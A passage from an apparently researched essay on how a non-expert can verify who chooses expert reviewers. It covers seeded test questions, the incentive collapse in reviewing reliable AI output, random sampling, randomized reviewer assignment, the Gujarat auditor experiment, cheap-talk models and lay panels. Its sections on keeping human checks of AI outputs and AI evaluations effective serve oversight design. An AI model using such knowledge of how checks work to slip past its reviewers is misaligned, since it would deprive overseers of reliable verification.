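The regress can stop at a result the director can understand without knowing the field. For example, someone could slip a rule with ten times the normal dose into a batch of real ones, and the director could see whether the reviewer reported it. The director still depends on whoever wrote the false rule, but that person only has to be right about one obvious mistake, can work at another hospital, and doesn't need to know who will review it. For software, the director may not need to trust anyone, because an engineer can break the program on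 purpose and show the director that it now attaches one patient's blood test to another patient's record.

### Seeded questions

A question like this, whose answer is already known, is a *seeded question*. It can test the router as well as the judge. For example, "What dose does the program suggest when a test result is missing?" should go to the software engineer, even though it mentions a dose. The hospital can mix twenty such questions with real ones, and a layperson can count how many reach the right person.

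Small tests give imprecise estimates. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted flaws, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Seeded questions cover only the flaws somebody thought to plant. Questions that test the router tend to be easy, because everyone has to agree where they belong. The hospital also has to make sure that a planted dose never reaches a patient.

### Why reliable AI makes careful checking expensive

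Seeded questions can also give reviewers a reason to be careful. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon describe a *human-AI contracting paradox*. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that people who check a reliable AI spend nearly all their effort on correct outputs, so an organization has to pay them more and more to stay vigilant.

Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer $5 worth of effort and catches every mistake, and the hospital pays a bonus for each correct final answer. A reviewer who simply accepts the AI's answer gets the bonus whenever the AI is right. Checking makes a difference only when the AI is wrong, so it is worth the effort only if

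bonus × AI's error rate ≥ $5

| AI's error rate | Smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10% | $50 |
| 1% | $500 |
| 0.1% | $5,000 |

The hospital would have to pay this bonus on every question, since the final answers would all be correct.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the payment needed to get careful reviews grows without limit as the AI's mistakes become rarer. More complicated rules of this kind may slow the growth but can't stop it. The proof covers ordinary spot checks and bonuses for agreeing with other reviewers, because someone who copies a nearly perfect AI does well on both.

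Their solution is to plant mistakes in the AI's answers. Suppose the hospital replaces 5% of the answers with wrong ones and pays $100 for each planted mistake that the reviewer corrects. A reviewer who checks carefully then earns an average of 0.05 × $100 = $5 per question, however rarely the AI itself is wrong.

Planting mistakes works as a test only if reviewers can't recognize them without doing the check. Yin, Su and Li suggest altering the AI's answers or reusing real mistakes that people corrected in the past. Real mistakes look more natural, but a very reliable AI makes few of them.

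The theory assumes that reviewers respond only to money and that the hospital can't fine them. A pharmacologist who could lose a license, or who cares about the patients, has other reasons to check. The paper's experiments also assume that people respond to pay as the model predicts, so they don't show how real reviewers would behave. Still, the paradox fits the users mentioned earlier who stopped reading their AI agents' requests for permission. It also applies to anyone who audits a good router, since nearly every assignment they look at will be fine.

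Wharton suggests that oversight takes less effort when an AI is predictably weak at some tasks, because people then know where to look. But people can be wrong about where an AI is weak. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how workers who misjudge an AI's ability decide how hard to work.

### Asking two specialists the same question

The hospital could also send some questions to two specialists, each chosen by a different person, and count how often the specialists disagree. The director can do this without knowing which specialist is right.

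Suppose well-matched specialists answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, badly matched ones are correct 60% of the time, and they all make mistakes independently. Two well-matched specialists would disagree on 18% of questions (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A well-matched specialist and a badly matched one would disagree on 42% (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6).

A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence about the router. If 5% of the router's assignments are bad and the second specialist is always suitable, a disagreement raises the chance of a bad assignment from 5% to only about 11%. Counting disagreements is more useful when one kind of question always goes to the wrong person. If the router sends all software questions to a pharmacologist, asking a software engineer the same 50 questions should produce about 21 disagreements instead of 9. But if the bad assignments are scattered, the overall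 rate of disagreement rises only from 18% to about 19%, which is too small a change to notice.

Double assignment also misses mistakes that both specialists make. If one router chooses both specialists, it can pick two who are known to agree.

### How many assignments should someone check?

A more direct check is to pick past assignments at random and ask whether each person was suitable for the question. Suppose 5% of assignments are bad and the check always recognizes a bad one. The chance that *n* randomly chosen assignments are all good is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 assignments this is just under 5%, so there is a 95% chance of finding at least one bad assignment. The number of checks needed is about the same whether the router has made 1,000 assignments or 100,000.

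If the check misses half of the bad assignments at random, each assignment chosen has only a 2.5% chance of exposing a problem. The 59 checks then have a 78% chance of finding at least one bad assignment, and the hospital needs 119 to get back to 95%. If 59 checks find nothing, the director can be fairly confident that fewer than 10% of assignments are bad, rather than the fewer than 5% that a perfect check would support.

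Doing more checks helps only if the checks miss bad assignments at random. If laypeople only compare job titles with questions, they will approve every pharmacologist assigned to warfarin questions who has never worked with the drug, and 10,000 checks would not reveal the problem.

Random checks can also miss bad assignments that are concentrated in a small group of questions. Suppose 1% of questions are high-risk, and the router assigns half of those badly and everything else well. Only 0.5% of all assignments are bad, so 59 random checks would have a 26% chance of finding one. Five random checks among the high-risk questions would have a 97% chance. The hospital should therefore sample its high-risk questions separately. Someone other than the router should draw the sample after the assignments are final. Otherwise, the router could assign only the sampled questions carefully.

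### Choosing at random from a qualified pool

Random assignment addresses the router who knows in advance how each pharmacologist will answer. It also helps when reviewers manipulate the assignment, a known problem at scientific conferences. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes reviewers who try to get a particular paper so that they can praise it as part of a deal with its authors. Others try to get papers they dislike in order to reject them, which is called "torpedo reviewing". Both can misstate their interests or expertise to look like the best match, and a program that always picks the best match will then give them the paper.

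Jecmen and colleagues propose limiting the chance that any reviewer gets any particular paper. The program finds the probabilities that give the best average match within these limits, then draws lots while keeping to everyone's workload. Suppose three pharmacologists have suitability scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 for a question. With a limit of 50%, the first two each get it half the time. The average score falls from 0.9 to 0.85, and someone who cheats to reach the top of the list gets the question only half the time.

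On data from a 2018 AI conference, a 50% limit kept 90.8% of the best possible total score. The program can also avoid assigning reviewers from the same institution to the same paper. Papers often have three reviewers, so two dishonest ones could outvote the third.

A matching score does not measure how good the reviews are. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023), Martin Saveski and colleagues estimated that randomizing assignments at two computer science venues lowered review quality only slightly. They judged quality by reviewers' own ratings of their expertise and confidence, which are weaker evidence than an independent assessment.

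Their method may be as useful to a hospital as their result. If the hospital sometimes overrides the router's first choice at random, it can compare how the first choices and the alternatives perform on similar questions. If the first choices are no better than the alternatives at predicting patients' blood test results, the router isn't adding much, and a layperson can see this from the numbers.

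A 50% limit still lets a manipulator succeed half the time. Random choice also doesn't fix a badly chosen pool of reviewers. A router who can't choose the reviewer may still be able to decide who counts as qualified, and could exclude the three pharmacologists who would call the rule unsafe. The hospital should therefore publish the pool and the criteria for joining it before anyone knows which plan will be reviewed.

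### Random assignment of pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who picks the judge comes from a two-year experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The law required certain industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about $480 on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about $800. Some auditors apparently skipped some of the measurements.

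The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- they paid auditors a fixed fee of about $900 from a common pool;
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more (about $1,050 for the most accurate half and $700 for the least accurate quarter).

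Repeat readings showed that audits were unreliable at the plants that still chose their own auditors. The auditors reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, and many of the numbers they reported were just below it.

The changes reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants that had not hired them, so the new system probably did not just attract more honest firms. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

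The sample was too small to test the four changes separately, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus mattered too. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat visits. Some false reporting continued, and over a longer period the auditors might have learned to collude with the people who checked them.

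The repeat visits served the same purpose as seeded questions. In 2012, the economist David Rahman proposed that an employer could test a monitor by secretly changing something and seeing whether the monitor reports it. The regulator in Gujarat didn't need to change anything, because pollution varies on its own and a second team can measure it. Nor did the regulator need to understand the chemistry to see that two readings from the same chimney were far apart.

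### What carries over to AI developers

An AI developer that chooses its own evaluators is much like a plant that hires its own auditor. Even if nobody falsifies anything, evaluators who want more work have a reason to avoid harsh verdicts. The evaluators in the previous section were not necessarily lenient, since the physicists OpenAI approached publicly criticized its first theorem and how it credited earlier work.

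If AI evaluation followed the Gujarat model, developers would pay into a common fund, an outside body would choose the evaluators at random, and a separate team would repeat perhaps a fifth of the tests unannounced. This suits tests that give a number, such as how often a model helps with a forbidden request. It is less suited to verdicts such as "this safety argument is convincing", because a second team that disagreed with the first might not be more accurate.

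More than 30 audit firms took part in Gujarat each year, while some AI questions have only a handful of suitable judges, most of whom may already have worked for a developer. Evaluators may also need months to learn how a system works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where it is expensive to get to know a client, auditors should stay longer than a year before another takes over. The regulator's power also mattered. Because it could have a plant's electricity cut off, accurate reports gave the dirtiest plants a reason to clean up. A developer that can ignore an unfavorable report has less reason to change anything.

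### Published reasons and interests

The router can also publish why it chose each person and what that person stands to gain. The director can then check whether the pharmacologist has worked on warfarin and who pays them. These checks catch careless choices and obvious conflicts of interest, but not undeclared interests or reasons the router made up afterwards.

Disclosing a financial interest can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of the coins in a jar, with advice from someone who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the other person's estimate was too high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when their interest was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. The people they advised discounted the advice after disclosure, but not enough, so their estimates were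 higher than when the interest was secret.

Knowing people's interests may be more useful for deciding what to ask them. Economists study this with models of *cheap talk*, meaning advice that takes no money or effort to give and that the listener can't verify. Suppose the right dose could be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and an adviser who knows it wants the director to choose a dose that is 0.1 higher. If the director believed exact numbers, the adviser would add 0.1 to all of them. In the standard model, the most the adviser can credibly say is whether the right dose is above or below 0.3, and the director then picks the middle of that range, 0.65 or 0.15. If the right dose is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. If the right dose is lower, the adviser prefers 0.15, and if it is higher, 0.65, so the adviser has no reason to lie.

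Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* adds a second adviser, who speaks after the first. Even then, the director can't always learn the whole truth. Consulting both advisers is never better than consulting one if both want too high a dose, but it always helps if one wants the dose too high and the other too low.

If two advisers both want a higher dose, the director could ask them separately and use the lower of their numbers. If one tells the truth, the other can't raise the dose by exaggerating. But Battaglini's 1999 draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* points out that this fails if advisers sometimes make mistakes, or if they agree beforehand to exaggerate.

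### Asking people about things they have no stake in

Battaglini (2002) found that the director can do much better when there are two things to decide. Suppose the hospital must set a warfarin dose and the number of blood tests. The laboratory head wants too many tests because they bring in money, but has no stake in the dose. The pharmacologist wants too low a dose for fear of being blamed for a bleed, but has no stake in the number of tests. If the director asks the laboratory head only about the dose and the pharmacologist only about the tests, neither can gain by lying.

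The method also works when nobody is neutral about either number. Suppose one adviser wants both numbers too high by the same amount, and another wants the first too high and the second too low by the same amount. The first adviser has no reason to misstate the difference between the right numbers, and the second has no reason to misstate their sum. If the first reports a difference of 2 and the second reports a sum of 10, the right numbers are 6 and 4. The biases can be of any strength, provided they don't point in the same direction or in exactly opposite ones.

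This result depends on the strong assumptions that both advisers know the right answer to both questions, that the director knows which way each adviser is biased, and that there is no limit on how large or small the right numbers could be. The first is the most troublesome here, because specialists by definition know much more about one question than the other. In the hospital example, the method sends the dosing question to the laboratory and the laboratory's question to the pharmacologist. It would be better to ask a pharmacologist from another hospital, who knows about dosing and won't get the blame.

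*Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) tested the idea in a laboratory. Two advisers knew the right answer on two issues, and a decision-maker had to find it among 129,600 possibilities. When each adviser was neutral on one issue, just under a quarter of the decisions were exactly right and many more were close. When both advisers were biased on both issues, decision-makers did worse. They treated the issues separately and ignored what the answers on one revealed about the other. Finding a neutral person for each question is therefore safer than expecting a director to work out sums and differences.

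Consulting more experts isn't always better. In Karakoç's model (*Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases*, 2022), the decision-maker doesn't know how biased the experts are, and consulting only one can be best. Kartik, Lee and Suen (*Investment in concealable information by biased experts*) reach a similar conclusion when gathering evidence takes effort or money, because each expert has less reason to look for it if others are looking too.

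The most practical check for a layperson is to ask, for each question separately, whether the expert has a stake in the answer. The AI vendor's consultant may be a poor choice to judge whether the plan is safe but a good one to say which hospitals already use it, because the director can call those hospitals to confirm.

### Appeals to another judge

An appeal lets anyone who knows something about a case point out a bad assignment that a random check would probably miss. But people appeal only when a verdict hurts them and they know it. For example, a vendor will contest a rejection, but patients put at risk by a mistaken approval may never hear of it.

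This imbalance can make approvals less safe. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 10 flawed plans and reject 50 others, 40 of them flawed and 10 sound. The vendors appeal all 50 rejections, and the appeal judge is right 90% of the time. The judge approves 9 of the sound plans but also 4 of the flawed ones. Total mistakes fall from 20 to 15, but the number of flawed plans in use rises from 10 to 14.

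Nurses, patients and any specialist the router passed over should be able to appeal approvals. The hospital could also send a random share of approvals to a second judge. Neither the vendor nor the router should choose that judge.

### Panels of laypeople

A group of laypeople may be better at reviewing the results of all these checks than a director who wants the plan to succeed. Several countries have used panels of laypeople to question experts. The Danish Board of Technology began holding *consensus conferences* in 1987, in which about 15 citizens prepare over several weekends, write their own questions, help choose the experts who will answer them, and publish a report. Laypeople therefore control part of the assignment, although the organizers usually draw up the list of experts.

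In Oregon, panels of about two dozen voters have spent several days questioning campaigners and experts about a proposed law before a referendum. The state then sends their findings to every voter. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (Gastil et al., 2018) reports a survey experiment in which reading one panel's statement changed what voters knew about the proposal and how they planned to vote. This is evidence that other people learn from such panels and take them seriously. It is harder to establish whether the panel believed the right experts, because a referendum question has no agreed correct answer to check the panel's findings against.

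Laypeople are worse at judging the science itself. In *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?* (2009), Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Kovera and Gabriel Nunez gave 248 jury-eligible people a written summary of a court case that included an expert's study, which in some versions had a serious flaw. People rated the study lower when it had no control group, but not when something else could have explained the result or when the researcher's expectations could have influenced it. None of the flaws affected their verdicts. Participants couldn't question the expert. Doing so might have helped, but only if they had known what to ask.

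A panel for the warfarin plan should therefore spend most of its time on things its members can check. They can count how many planted mistakes the reviewers caught, ask who decided which pharmacologists were qualified, and find out who paid whom. They can also ask each specialist to name a competent colleague who disagrees, and invite that colleague. If the two specialists argue in front of the panel, its members can use the signs Goldman describes, though they run the same risk of favoring the better debater.

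A panel that needs several days for one subject can't review thousands of assignments, but it could set the router's rules and check a random sample of them, including most of the high-risk questions. Its members also depend on the staff who brief them. A public lottery would show that nobody picked the members, but it wouldn't show what the staff left out of the briefing, so the hospital could let any specialist add a page to it without the staff's approval.
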